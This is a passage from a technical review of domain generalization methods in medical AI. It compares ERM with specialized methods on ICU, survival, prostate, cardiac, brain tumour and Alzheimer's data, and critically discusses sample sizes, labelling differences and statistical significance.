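The team then compared ERM with five domain generalization methods, holding out each database in turn and selecting models on data from the other three. The table shows the average AUROC over the four held-out databases.

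| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| GroupDRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| MLDG | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.737 |
| VREx | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Fishr | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.590 |

GroupDRO's average lead over ERM is about 0.001 across all 12 combinations of task and database. VREx produced the largest single gain, raising the kidney injury score in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the score on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. A developer with no data from the new hospital could not tell whether VREx would raise or lower the score there.

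Unlike Zhang's original split, this test had room for improvement. A model trained on Swiss patients scored 0.826 for kidney injury there, well above ERM's 0.683. But as with the chest X-rays, differences in labelling may explain some of the gaps. For instance, the researchers normally required both antibiotics and a laboratory culture to identify a suspected infection, but had to rely on antibiotics alone in eICU and HiRID.

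Comparing a model's scores at the old and new hospitals can hide how far it falls short of a model trained at the new ones. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 in Boston, so it seemed to transfer without loss, but a model trained on Boston's own patients scored 0.824 there.

### Nine databases and anchor regression

More varied hospitals might give special methods a better chance. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), Londschien, Burger and colleagues assembled nine databases with 400,000 patients from the United States, Europe and China. They trained on six and reserved three unusual ones for testing: a Chinese children's hospital, a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections, and a Chicago network with sparser records.

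Their method, anchor regression, penalizes average errors that differ from zero at any training database. If r is the error for one observation, n_e is the number of observations in database e and r̄_e is their average error, it minimizes

Σ_e [ Σ r² + (γ − 1) n_e r̄_e² ].

At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Suppose two databases have 100 observations each, with average errors of 0.2 and −0.2. The penalty adds (γ − 1) × 100 × 0.04 for each database, which comes to 32 in total when γ = 5. As with CIV-DG, a model that can identify the database could avoid the penalty by learning each database's average outcome.

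For linear models, the method guards against shifts that resemble the differences between training databases but are larger. Londschien and colleagues also built a version from decision trees, which lacks the same guarantee. They report that the penalty improved performance on unseen databases, particularly the most dissimilar ones. This fits Zhang's artificial tests, where special methods helped only when the shift was severe.

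The researchers also say that a hospital with very few local patients should use the external model unchanged. As it collects more data, it should refit that model to its own patients, and once it has enough, it should train only on them. They cite work by Burger and colleagues in which quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

MIMIC-IV, with over 90,000 stays, may already be in the last group. In *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024), the best model on one 24-hour prediction task scored 97.3% on new MIMIC-IV patients when trained on MIMIC-IV alone and 96.1% when trained on all the databases.

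### Survival after cancer treatment

In *Evaluating Domain Generalization for Survival Analysis in Clinical Studies*, Pfisterer, Harbron and colleagues (2022) tested whether domain generalization methods help when a model has only about five inputs. They predicted survival in patients with lymphoma or lung cancer, using data from clinical trials and routine health records. None of their five tests held out a hospital, but the tests covered other changes that a medical model may face.

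The table gives the C-index, which extends AUROC to survival times. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk.

| Change between training and test | ERM | Best special method, chosen on test data | Special method, chosen on training domains | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial to routine care | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
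| Lung cancer subtype | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Treatment group | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Younger to older patients | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Lower to higher risk | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The best special method beat ERM in two of the five tests. With a selection rule that a developer could use in practice, only the lead on treatment groups remained clear. That lead came from a linear method that, like DANN, is designed to learn features from which a second model can't identify the domain. IRM scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, in three tests.

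The oracle scored below ERM in the last two tests, probably because the test domains had only 191 and 151 patients.

Pfisterer's team then made the lung cancer shift larger by removing trials from the training data, two at a time. ERM's score fell from 0.63 to 0.56, while the special methods' score fell from 0.63 to 0.59. This gap suggests that the special methods help more when the shift is larger, but removing trials also left fewer patients and less variety in the training data.

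## Prostate MRI: outlining the gland at sites not used in training

Segmentation models outline an organ instead of giving each patient a single label. Their Dice score measures how much the model's outline overlaps an expert's. In a 2026 comparison on the main multi-site prostate collection, ordinary training (ERM) had a Dice score of 83.0% at unseen sites, and the best special method with the same strong augmentation had 84.7%. With only five labelled patients, the scores were 27.8% and 64.2%, respectively.

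### Six sites, 116 patients

Researchers have used this collection of MRI scans from the public datasets NCI-ISBI13, I2CVB and PROMISE12 since 2020. The patient counts below come from *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (Thaler, Urschler and colleagues, 2025). The scan settings come from *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (Hong and Liu, 2025), which used five of the collection's six sites.

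| Site | Dataset | Patients | Field strength (tesla) | Coil | Slice spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Radboud, Netherlands | NCI-ISBI13 | 30 | 3 | surface | 3.6–4 mm |
| B: Boston Medical Center | NCI-ISBI13 | 30 | 1.5 | endorectal | 3 mm |
| C: I2CVB | I2CVB | 19 | 3 | not listed | 1.25 mm |
| D: University College London | PROMISE12 | 13 | 1.5 and 3 | not listed | 3–3.6 mm |
| E: Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | PROMISE12 | 12 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
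| F: Haukeland, Norway | PROMISE12 | 12 | 1.5 | endorectal | 3.6 mm |

An endorectal coil is a receiver that staff place in the patient's rectum. It makes nearby tissue look brighter in the image and can press the prostate out of shape. The patients also differ between sites, and Thaler's team notes that prostate cancer is very common among those at site C.

The experts who drew the reference outlines also worked under different instructions. For NCI-ISBI13, they were asked to outline two zones of the prostate, which users of the collection merge into one outline. For PROMISE12, they were asked to outline the whole gland. It is unclear how much this affects prostate scores, but Thaler's team thinks different outlines partly explain a gap in scores on abdominal scans. In one MRI dataset, the experts had counted the renal pelvis, where urine collects, as part of the kidney. Models trained on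 that dataset scored 9.5 points below a model trained on the target CT dataset, while models trained on another MRI dataset scored 2.7 points below it.

### What a dozen patients can establish

Thaler's team trained a model at site A and tested it on the 12 patients at site E. The average Dice was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points between patients. The standard error is therefore 4.2/√12, or 1.2 points. The 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors each way, from about 83.5% to 88.9%, and includes a rival method's 87.2%.

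With the same spread between patients, the interval would widen quickly as the test set shrank:

| Test patients | 95% interval | Where such a test set occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ± 1.6 points | all of site A or B |
| 12 | ± 2.7 points | all of site E or F |
| 3 | ± 10.4 points | Hong and Liu's smallest test sets |
| 2 | ± 37.7 points | four of Thaler's comparisons with local models |

Comparisons can be more precise than this when two methods outline the same patients, because a difficult scan usually lowers both scores. Suppose one method leads by an average of 1 point across 12 patients, and the lead varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The interval for the lead is 0.05 to 1.95 points, which just excludes zero. This interval accounts only for variation from the choice of patients, not from the random seed or the choice of site.

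### SAML, BigAug and GIN

SAML (shape-aware meta-learning), which Quande Liu and colleagues published in 2020, extends the meta-learning method MLDG by adding two penalties to the loss on the training sites held back at each step. One discourages ragged outlines by penalizing

P² / (4πA),

where P is the outline's perimeter and A its area. This equals 1 for a circle and 1.27 for a square, and it grows as the outline becomes more irregular. The other penalty encourages features along the gland's edge to be similar across sites and different from features of the background. SAML therefore assumes that prostates have similar, compact shapes everywhere, even when scanners make them look different. The compactness penalty can't correct an outline that is smooth but in the wrong place.

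BigAug, from Ling Zhang and colleagues in the same year, changes the training images instead of the loss. It applies a random series of transformations that alter an image's sharpness, noise, brightness and contrast, and the shape and position of the anatomy. Nine transformations, each either used or skipped, would give 512 possible combinations. BigAug needs no site labels and can train on data from a single site.

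GIN, which Cheng Ouyang and colleagues developed, changes images in ways that are harder to specify by hand. It passes each training image through a small convolutional network, whose random weights are redrawn each time and never trained, and then blends the result with the original. Suppose the prostate has a brightness of 0.3 and the surrounding tissue 0.6. A random filter that multiplies by −1 gives −0.3 and −0.6, so the prostate becomes the brighter one. Its outline doesn't move, and the model can't rely on the prostate being dark.

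Ouyang's team usually combines GIN with a second step, IPA, which mixes two randomly altered versions of an image using a smooth random map, so different regions change in different ways. Training then adds a consistency penalty when the model gives different outlines for different versions of the same scan.

Early single-site results on the collection varied widely. In one set of scores that Thaler's team reproduces, models trained with BigAug only at site A averaged 77.0% at the other five sites. A later method, HSD, scored 82.0% with a convolutional network and 87.8% with a transformer, so changing the network added 5.8 points. In another set, which averages over all six choices of training site, GIN with IPA scored 70.1%. Neither set includes a score for ordinary training, so these results don't show how much the methods improved on it.

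### What basic augmentation adds

Hong and Liu tested ordinary training with and without augmentation. They held out each of five sites in turn and trained a standard segmentation network, a U-Net, on the other four. Their basic augmentation consisted of random flips, rotations, shifts, and changes in scale, noise and brightness. All the special methods in the table used it too.

| Method | Average Dice at the held-out site |
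|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 79.4 |
| Mixup | 80.3 |
| ERM, basic augmentation | 82.9 |
| BigAug | 84.6 |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 85.0 |
| Aegis, which recalibrates features | 86.3 |
| UniDDG, Hong and Liu's method | 87.0 |
| Trained on the test site, basic augmentation | 85.3 |

Basic augmentation alone added 3.5 points, about twice what BigAug added on top of it. Most of the gain came from site B, which used an endorectal coil. The score there rose from 74.2% to 83.4%, while the score at site A rose by less than a point.

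UniDDG beat augmented ERM by 4.0 points on average and led at all five sites. It uses one network to represent the anatomy in a scan and another to represent its appearance. During training, it builds an image from the anatomy of one scan and the appearance of another, and penalizes the model if the outline changes. Hospitals using the finished model need only the anatomy network and the part that draws the outline.

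Hong and Liu found that scans from one hospital can differ as much as scans from different hospitals, so UniDDG treats every image as its own domain and ignores site labels. To support this choice, they shuffled the site labels for two methods that use them. DoFE's score fell from 84.8% to 83.0%, and CDDSA's fell from 83.5% to 80.6%. These drops show that wrong labels can hurt, but they also suggest that the correct labels carried useful information, since shuffling meaningless labels should do little harm. A version of UniDDG that grouped appearances by hospital scored 86.0%, about one point below the original, but it also used an additional penalty, so the grouping may not explain the whole difference.

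UniDDG's lead over ERM is promising but imprecisely measured. The five test sets contained only 22 patients in total, and Hong and Liu trained each model once. They tried 15 settings for UniDDG's penalties but describe no similar search for ERM.

The comparison with the strongest competing method, DFQ, is also hard to interpret. Hong and Liu report averages of 86.96% for UniDDG and 86.82% for DFQ, with a p-value of 0.033, but DFQ's scores at the five sites average 86.52%, so its reported average appears to be wrong. UniDDG's lead is under half a point with either DFQ average, and the test does not account for variation between training runs.

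The model trained on the test site is a weak oracle here. At site D it was trained on only ten patients and scored 78.5%, while augmented ERM scored 84.3% after training on the other four sites. When UniDDG beats this oracle, it does so partly because it had more training data.

### Can one site's data match a local model?

Thaler's team tested a harder version of the problem, in which the model trains at one site and must work at the other five. Its method, SRCSM, extends random convolution in two ways:

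1. During training, it draws a separate random network for each labelled region, so the prostate and its surroundings change independently. It blends the results near the outline, because a sharp artificial edge would reveal the answer.
2. At test time, it adjusts the brightness of each new scan to resemble the training scans. If a point is brighter than 70% of the new scan, it receives the brightness at the 70th percentile of an average training scan.

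The second step uses only the scan that the model is about to outline, so, unlike ARM, it does not need a batch of images from the new hospital.

Averaged over the six choices of training site, SRCSM scored 88.2%. The next-best method, an adaptation of a large pretrained segmentation model, scored 79.0%. The nine-point difference can't be attributed to the method alone, because Thaler's team copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers. The team also centred every scan approximately on the gland, which makes the gland easier to find, and the earlier papers may not have done this.

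The team tested standard augmentation alone for abdominal organs but not for the prostate. With training on CT and testing on MRI, standard augmentation scored 8.3% on the abdominal organs, adding ordinary random convolution raised this to 85.4%, and the full method reached 89.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from random convolution, the older idea. CT and MRI differ far more than MRI scans from two hospitals do, so random convolution has less variation to correct in the prostate collection.

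To see how much performance drops when the site changes, the team compared SRCSM with models trained on the test site. Each SRCSM score below is the average for five models, one trained on each of the other sites.

| Test site | Test scans | Trained on the test site | SRCSM, trained elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 90.8 | 91.2 | −0.4 |
| B | 3 | 93.0 | 89.6 | 3.4 |
| C | 2 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 12.0 |
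| D | 2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| E | 2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| F | 2 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 1.8 |

The average gap is 2.8 points, or 1.0 without site C. This suggests that a model from another hospital can perform almost as well as a local one. But the test used only 14 scans, so the matching scores at sites D and E could easily be due to chance.

Thaler's team attributes the large gap at site C to differences in coils, scanners and patients' health. But in a separate experiment, SRCSM trained at site A scored 89.7% across all 19 patients at site C, so the site may not always be difficult. The average of 81.7% may reflect poor results from some of the other training sites, or two unusually hard test scans.

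### Strong augmentation for every method

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, came closest to an equal comparison. They trained ERM and eight specialized methods with the same network and many augmentations, including noise, blur, lower resolution, uneven brightness, and changes in contrast and shape. They also tuned the main setting of each rival method that had one.

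Their own method, MaskGen, addresses a weakness of relying only on features that stay the same between hospitals. It obtains such features from anatomix, a network pretrained on synthetic images to represent anatomy in much the same way whatever the scanner. The team argues that these features leave out useful details that are visible in the scan. If X_s stands for the stable features, X_u for the scan itself and Y for the correct outline, then at any site e

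H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the outline. Under the team's assumptions, the best model for a site therefore uses both.

Simply supplying both does not solve the problem. The scan predicts the outline so well at the training sites that a model can largely ignore the stable features, and it then fails when the scans change. MaskGen prevents this by randomly hiding some of its inputs during training. In a simplified version, training minimizes

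π₁ R(both) + π₂ R(scan only) + π₃ R(stable features only),

where R is the average loss with those inputs and each π is how often they appear. A model that ignored the stable features would do badly on the last term.

The argument is incomplete because the inequality compares the best possible models for each site, while a developer has only a model trained elsewhere. If the link between brightness and the prostate's edge differs at the new site, using the scan could make the outline worse. Experiments are needed to determine whether the scan helps more than it harms.

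On the prostate validation scans, the stable features alone scored 83.7%, the features and the scan together scored 84.5%, and the two together with half the inputs hidden scored 87.2%, which supports the argument. However, when the team replaced anatomix with another pretrained network, nnInteractive, the features alone scored 87.8% and the best combination scored 88.1%, so adding the scan made almost no difference. nnInteractive was trained on many real scans, and if these included scans from the prostate collection, its scores would be too high.

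For the main test, the team split the collection into 49 training scans, 25 validation scans and 42 test scans from different sites. These counts are consistent with each group containing two whole sites. A second experiment used only five training patients. The table gives average Dice scores, with the standard error in brackets.

| Method | 49 training scans | 5 training patients |
|---|---|---|
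| ERM | 83.0 (0.7) | 27.8 (5.0) |
| GIN | 82.1 (0.8) | 20.3 (4.3) |
| MixStyle, which mixes feature statistics | 82.3 (0.7) | 25.0 (5.1) |
| Mixup | 82.5 (0.7) | 53.2 (3.4) |
| RSC | 83.4 (0.6) | 28.5 (5.2) |
| DSBN, which normalizes each domain separately | 83.4 (0.6) | 44.1 (5.2) |
| CutOut, which hides part of the image | 84.0 (0.6) | 40.8 (4.5) |
| GIN with IPA | 84.1 (0.6) | 27.9 (5.1) |
| MaskGen | 84.7 (0.5) | 64.2 (4.4) |

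With 49 training scans and the same augmentation for every method, the eight domain generalization methods beat ERM by at most 1.7 points, and three scored below it. MaskGen's lead is about two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. Comparing the methods patient by patient might give a clearer result, but the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

Pretraining may explain much of that lead. When Diaz and colleagues fine-tuned anatomix itself with ordinary training, it scored 84.2%, half a point below MaskGen. GIN with IPA led ERM by 1.1 points, or 1.2 standard errors. On another dataset, it took more than five times as long to train.

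The training recipe mattered more. nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation package, scored 71.6% with its default augmentation, 11.4 points below the team's ERM. The team attributes the gap to its own stronger augmentation, but the network and training procedure also differed, and the team ran nnU-Net without its usual combination of five models.

UniDDG's four-point lead in Hong and Liu's study is larger than any lead here, but their ERM was trained with weaker augmentation and their test had about half as many patients. None of the three recent studies included CORAL, DANN or IRM, so they provide no direct evidence of how those invariance penalties perform on prostate scans.

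With five training patients, MaskGen scored 36.4 points higher than ERM, a gap of more than five standard errors. Hiding inputs seems important, since it raised MaskGen's validation score from 68.4% to 82.5%. Simple Mixup also nearly doubled ERM's test score. But these results come from only one random choice of five patients, and a different five could change the ranking.

The test sites were also much harder than the validation sites when labels were scarce. Mixup scored 79.0% in validation and 53.2% in the test, and MaskGen fell from 82.5% to 64.2%. More labelled patients helped more than any of the methods did. ERM gained 55 points with 49 scans and longer training.

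## Cardiac and brain MRI competitions with hidden test hospitals

Unlike public benchmarks, competitions can hide their test scans, as the MIDOG challenges did, so that teams cannot tune their methods to them. The top three teams in the main cardiac MRI competition all used ordinary training with heavy augmentation rather than methods that target differences between hospitals. The organizers of a brain tumour competition had models tested at 32 institutions. Typical scores were high, but the models drew badly wrong tumour outlines for some patients, including some at hospitals that had supplied training data.

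### M&Ms: six hospitals, four scanner makers

Campello, Gkontra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation*, report the results of the 2020 M&Ms challenge. Teams had to outline three parts of the heart: the cavities of the left and right ventricles and the muscle around the left one. The 375 scans came from six hospitals:

| Hospital | Scanner maker | Training scans | Test scans |
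|---|---|---|---|
| Vall d'Hebron, Barcelona | Siemens | 75 | 16 |
| McGill, Montreal | Siemens | none | 24 |
| Sagrada Familia, Barcelona | Philips | 50 | 19 |
| Hamburg-Eppendorf, Hamburg | Philips | 25 | 21 |
| Dexeus, Barcelona | GE | 25, without outlines | 40 |
| Creu Blanca, Barcelona | Canon | none | 40 |

An expert at each hospital drew the outlines, and four researchers then revised them all under one set of rules. Differences in labelling are therefore less likely to cause low scores here than in the prostate collection. The organizers banned outside data and pretrained models.

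The 25 unlabelled GE scans came from the same hospital as the GE test scans, so a method that trained on them was doing domain adaptation. No team had any Canon scans, but each could have up to seven versions of its software scored on 40 hidden validation scans, ten of them from Canon. Choosing a version by that score uses data from the test hospital, although seven attempts on ten scans allow little tuning.

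### nnU-Net is ordinary training with a good recipe

The top three teams all built on nnU-Net, a segmentation system that automatically configures its preprocessing, network, training schedule and post-processing for each dataset. By default, it augments the training images by rotating, scaling, mirroring and blurring them, adding noise, lowering their resolution, and changing their brightness and contrast. nnU-Net does not use hospital labels or penalize differences between hospitals, so it is a form of empirical risk minimization (ERM).

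Three other teams tried to remove information about the scanner. One trained a classifier to recognize the scanner's manufacturer, then altered the training images until the classifier failed. The other two used DANN's adversarial training, treating each manufacturer as a domain.

The table gives Dice scores in per cent from the results of Campello and colleagues, averaged over the three heart structures. The organizers ran the two baselines.

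| Entry | Siemens | Philips | GE | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: U-Net, no augmentation | 86.8 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 85.9 |
| Baseline: 2D nnU-Net | 86.6 | 86.8 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| 1st: nnU-Net, extra augmentation | 88.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| 2nd: nnU-Net, extra augmentation | 88.4 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| 3rd: nnU-Net, extra augmentation | 87.8 | 88.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| 4th: images altered to hide the maker | 86.8 | 88.6 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
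| 6th: adversarial training | 87.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| 10th: adversarial training | 85.5 | 85.0 | 80.2 | 84.6 |

Canon was the only scanner maker absent from the training data, yet the U-Net without augmentation did worse on GE scans. Compared with its average on Siemens and Philips, it lost 5.2 points on GE and 1.1 on Canon. The GE drop may not be due to the scanner, because every GE scan came from one hospital with an unusual mix of patients, including 19 of the collection's 25 patients with hypertensive heart disease.

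The winning entry beat the nnU-Net baseline by 2.0 points on Canon, 2.3 on Siemens and 2.5 on Philips, so most of its advantage was a general improvement rather than better transfer to new scanners. The lead was somewhat larger only on GE, at 3.2 points. The extra augmentation included added noise, changes in contrast and histogram matching, which gives one scan the brightness distribution of another. Augmentation may not explain the whole improvement, because the baseline was limited to a two-dimensional network and the winning entry was not. The winning team included Fabian Isensee, the lead author of nnU-Net.

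The results are weak evidence against removing scanner information. The teams in fourth and sixth place did not vary the brightness or contrast of their training images, so the challenge did not test whether their methods would help when combined with strong augmentation. The fourth-placed entry scored as well on GE as the second-placed one and trained in 6 hours, while the winner took 60. The rules allowed it to use the unlabelled GE scans, which could explain why it did relatively better on GE than on Canon. The tenth-placed team combined adversarial training with brightness and contrast changes and finished below both baselines, but its network was much smaller than most.

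Half of the 14 teams did worse than the baselines. The last-placed team trained on images produced by a generative network, and its score fell to 37.7% on Canon scans and to 14.7% for the right ventricle on those scans. The network could imitate GE scans but not Canon scans, which the team had never seen.

Training on one manufacturer's scans did not guarantee good results on that manufacturer's other scanners. Across all the teams, scores were lower in Montreal than at Vall d'Hebron, although both used Siemens scanners. The Montreal scanner was a different model with twice the field strength.

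### M&Ms-2: new diseases instead of new hospitals

The successor to M&Ms is less useful as a test of new hospitals because every hospital in it supplied training data. Its dataset, described in *Deep Learning Segmentation of the Right Ventricle in Cardiac MRI* (Martín-Isla, Campello and colleagues, 2023), covers 360 patients and healthy volunteers from three of the Spanish hospitals in M&Ms, scanned on nine scanner models from Siemens, Philips and GE. Instead of holding out a hospital, the organizers left two diseases out of the training data: a dilated right ventricle and a leaking tricuspid valve.

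The top six teams all used nnU-Net. The top five averaged a Dice score of 92.2% on the standard stack of heart slices, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points between scanners. This shows that a model can handle many scanners at once when it has trained on scans from them. Scores were lower on the two new diseases than on nearly all the familiar ones. The exception was hearts with a hole between the upper chambers, which were also hard to segment, perhaps because three of the ten test patients had a closure device visible in the image.

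Average Dice was 4.2 points higher than in the first challenge. Methods may have improved in the year between the two, but scores could also have risen because there were no new hospitals or scanner makers.

The third-place entry used nnU-Net's default networks and had the highest Dice on the standard slices, 94.0% when the heart was full and 91.4% when it had contracted. The winner replaced part of the network with a more flexible design and scored 93.4% and 91.0%, but the ranking also counted boundary errors and a second view of the heart. One team adjusted its images to reduce differences between scanner makers and finished 13th of 15, but it also used a different network, so its low rank is not evidence that the adjustment did harm.

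### FeTS 2022: sending the models to the hospitals

The M&Ms organizers had to collect every test scan in one place, which privacy rules often prevent. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge instead sent the models to each institution, where staff ran them on local scans and returned the scores. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report how 41 models for outlining glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, performed on 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. The organizers used MedPerf, a platform described in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*.

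Teams trained their models on data from 1,251 patients at 23 sites. Of the 32 test institutions, 24 had supplied no training data. Only five of the 41 models were new entries. The other 36 came from BraTS 2021, an earlier brain tumour competition that used the same training images.

A model had to outline the whole tumour, its core, and the part that brightens after an injection of contrast dye. The top-ranked model's median Dice, averaged over these three regions, was above 90% at most institutions. For comparison, human experts agree with each other at about 83%. Zenk and colleagues conclude that a large and varied training set can be enough for models to perform well at most new hospitals, even if they were not designed for this.

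At least four institutions had clearly lower scores, usually for the core and the brightening region. The leading models scored close together at any one institution, but scores varied much more between institutions, so a model's overall average is a poor guide to how well it would work at a particular hospital.

Average scores also hid failures in individual patients. Suppose a model scores 92% on 95 patients and 20% on the other five. Its mean is 88.4% and its median is 92%, and a reader couldn't tell from either figure that one patient in twenty received a useless outline. The top-ranked model had failures like this both at new institutions and at those that had supplied training data, so a change of hospital cannot explain them all. Zenk's team inspected bad cases among the scans it held centrally and found that models had mistaken other brain disease for swelling around the tumour and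 missed small bright spots separate from the main tumour.

Some apparent failures were errors in the reference outlines. One of the organizers inspected the scans of 1,201 patients from the 16 institutions able to share them and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), which the team excluded from the final analysis. When the team ranked patients by how well the BraTS 2021 winner's outlines matched the reference, the lowest-scoring fifth contained 54.4% of the errors. If that ranking covered the 1,201 inspected patients, about 28% of the lowest-scoring fifth had a faulty reference. The other 16 institutions did not share their scans, so nobody could check them centrally.

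The way the sites made their reference outlines could also have raised the scores. The organizers gave participating hospitals software that drew a first outline using BraTS-trained models, including an nnU-Net, and local experts then corrected it. Corrected outlines tend to stay close to the first version, so a similar model could score higher against them than against outlines drawn from scratch.

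Four of the five top-ranked models used nnU-Net, alone or with other networks, and the winner combined ten trained models. The five new entrants knew which institution each training scan came from, but none developed a method that used this information. FeTS therefore provides no evidence for or against methods that compare hospitals. Only one of the 41 models was designed to handle a change of hospital. It used a form of adaptation, recalculating some of the network's internal averages from the test images, and ranked ninth.

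Setting up the software to run the models at hospitals took several weeks, mostly because the organizers had to solve technical problems remotely. Five institutions could run only some of the models. The organizers also received few details about patients and scanners, so they could not determine why scores were low at particular sites.

### Adding to nnU-Net's augmentation

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of components that competition entries combine. In *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025) kept nnU-Net fixed and added two augmentations to its defaults. Mixup here blends two scans and their segmentation outlines. Auxiliary Fourier augmentation (AFA) adds a wave pattern of random frequency to the scan and leaves the outline unchanged.

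The team trained heart models on 100 scans from a hospital in Dijon and prostate models on 139 scans from the Prostate158 dataset. It tested each model on new scans from the same source, on copies of those scans with artificial defects, and on a different dataset. For the heart models, this was M&Ms, which its organizers had released after the competition. The team used no data from the new hospitals to train the models, so this is domain generalization from a single source. The table gives Dice scores in per cent.

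| Test scans | Default augmentation | With Mixup | With AFA | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, same source | 92.5 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| Heart, artificial defects | 80.1 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| Heart, M&Ms | 87.0 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Prostate, same source | 82.5 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| Prostate, artificial defects | 73.0 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Prostate, different dataset | 70.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 73.2 |

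On the artificially altered heart scans, the two additions together raised Dice by 6.1 points. On real scans from other hospitals, they raised it by 1.0 point, and Mixup alone achieved the same gain. The artificial test probably overstates AFA's benefit, because one of its 14 defects, spike noise, closely resembles what AFA does during training. Spike noise comes from stray radio signals that add a wave pattern to the scan, and AFA adds a similar pattern. Vaish and colleagues never trained on the test defects themselves.

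On the real heart scans, nnU-Net with its default augmentation scored only 1.2 points below a model trained on M&Ms data, which scored 88.2%, so there was little room for improvement. The comparison is rough because the 88.2% comes from the original competition, which had 160 test scans, while Vaish's team tested on 268. The gap may be small partly because the M&Ms organizers had adopted the outlining rules of the Dijon dataset. Mixup had a clearer effect on the worst boundary errors, reducing the 95th-percentile distance between the model's outline and the expert's from 8.0 to 5.7 mm.

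The prostate gap was ten times as large, at 12.1 points. A model trained on the second dataset scored 82.6%, and Mixup closed about a quarter of the gap. Mixup did not help in Diaz and colleagues' comparison on the multi-site prostate collection when the model had 49 labelled training scans, so its benefit seems to depend on the data and the rest of the training setup.

### Removing scanner information from nnU-Net

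In *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation*, Preložnik and Špiclin (2026) tested whether removing scanner information helps a network that already has nnU-Net's augmentation, which the M&Ms challenge could not test. White-matter lesions are small areas of damage in the brain, common in multiple sclerosis, and models that outline them can fail badly on new scanners. The researchers cite a 2021 competition in which the top team's Dice fell from 52% on familiar scanners to 26% on an unfamiliar one.

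Like DANN, their method trains the feature extractor to prevent a classifier from identifying the scanner, but it attaches a separate classifier to each of the extractor's six stages. With two scanners, the target is a probability of 50% for each. The penalty is the KL divergence from that target, which is about 0.37 when the classifier assigns 90% to one scanner, 0.02 at 60%, and zero at 50%.

Applying this penalty all the time harmed the outlines. The method therefore waits until a classifier has beaten chance by a set margin for many steps in a row before applying the penalty at that stage.

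The training data were 40 scans, half from a Philips scanner and half from a Siemens scanner. The test data included 153 scans from other scanners and datasets, some from GE scanners, which were not in the training data. Preložnik and Špiclin call their method unsupervised domain adaptation, but it uses no scans from the test scanners, so it is domain generalization as defined here.

They report that the method found more lesions, limited false detections, and improved both overlap and lesion volume estimates compared with the benchmark models. This supports removing scanner information more directly than the M&Ms results do, because the method and its baseline use the same network. However, the method could compare only two scanners during training.

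Preložnik and Špiclin got better results when they left the scans mostly unprocessed. Removing noise and correcting uneven brightness, which are standard steps meant to make scans more alike, could worsen the outlines and reduce the benefit of removing scanner information.

### Ten seeds and a correction for multiple tests

Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, did more to account for chance than most of the studies above. Their models classify a brain scan as showing normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They trained the models on 4,647 people from one American research collection, NACC, and tested them on 3,126 people from three others. They chose all settings using NACC alone and used no data from the other collections until the models were final.

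The proposed method, EM₁, extends MixStyle, which blends the mean and spread of one scan's features with those of another scan. EM₁ also uses the features' skewness, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. The baseline is the same network without this step. The table compares them over ten seeds by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three diagnoses.

| Test cohort | Baseline | EM₁ | Gain (95% interval) | p-value | Corrected p-value |
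|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0.027 (0.005–0.049) | 0.015 | 0.046 |
| AIBL | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.052 (0.012–0.093) | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.505 | 0.539 | 0.034 (0.004–0.063) | 0.023 | 0.068 |

The team made three comparisons in each cohort because it also tested a second version of its method, EM₂. To account for multiple tests, it used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. After the correction, the gain over the baseline was significant in two cohorts but not in OASIS-3.

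Whether EM₁'s gains over the baseline are significant depends on how many comparisons the multiple-testing correction covers. All three gains are significant if it covers only the three comparisons between EM₁ and the baseline, but none is if it covers all nine comparisons in the three cohorts. The evidence for a gain is therefore moderate, although EM₁ improved on the baseline in all three comparisons.

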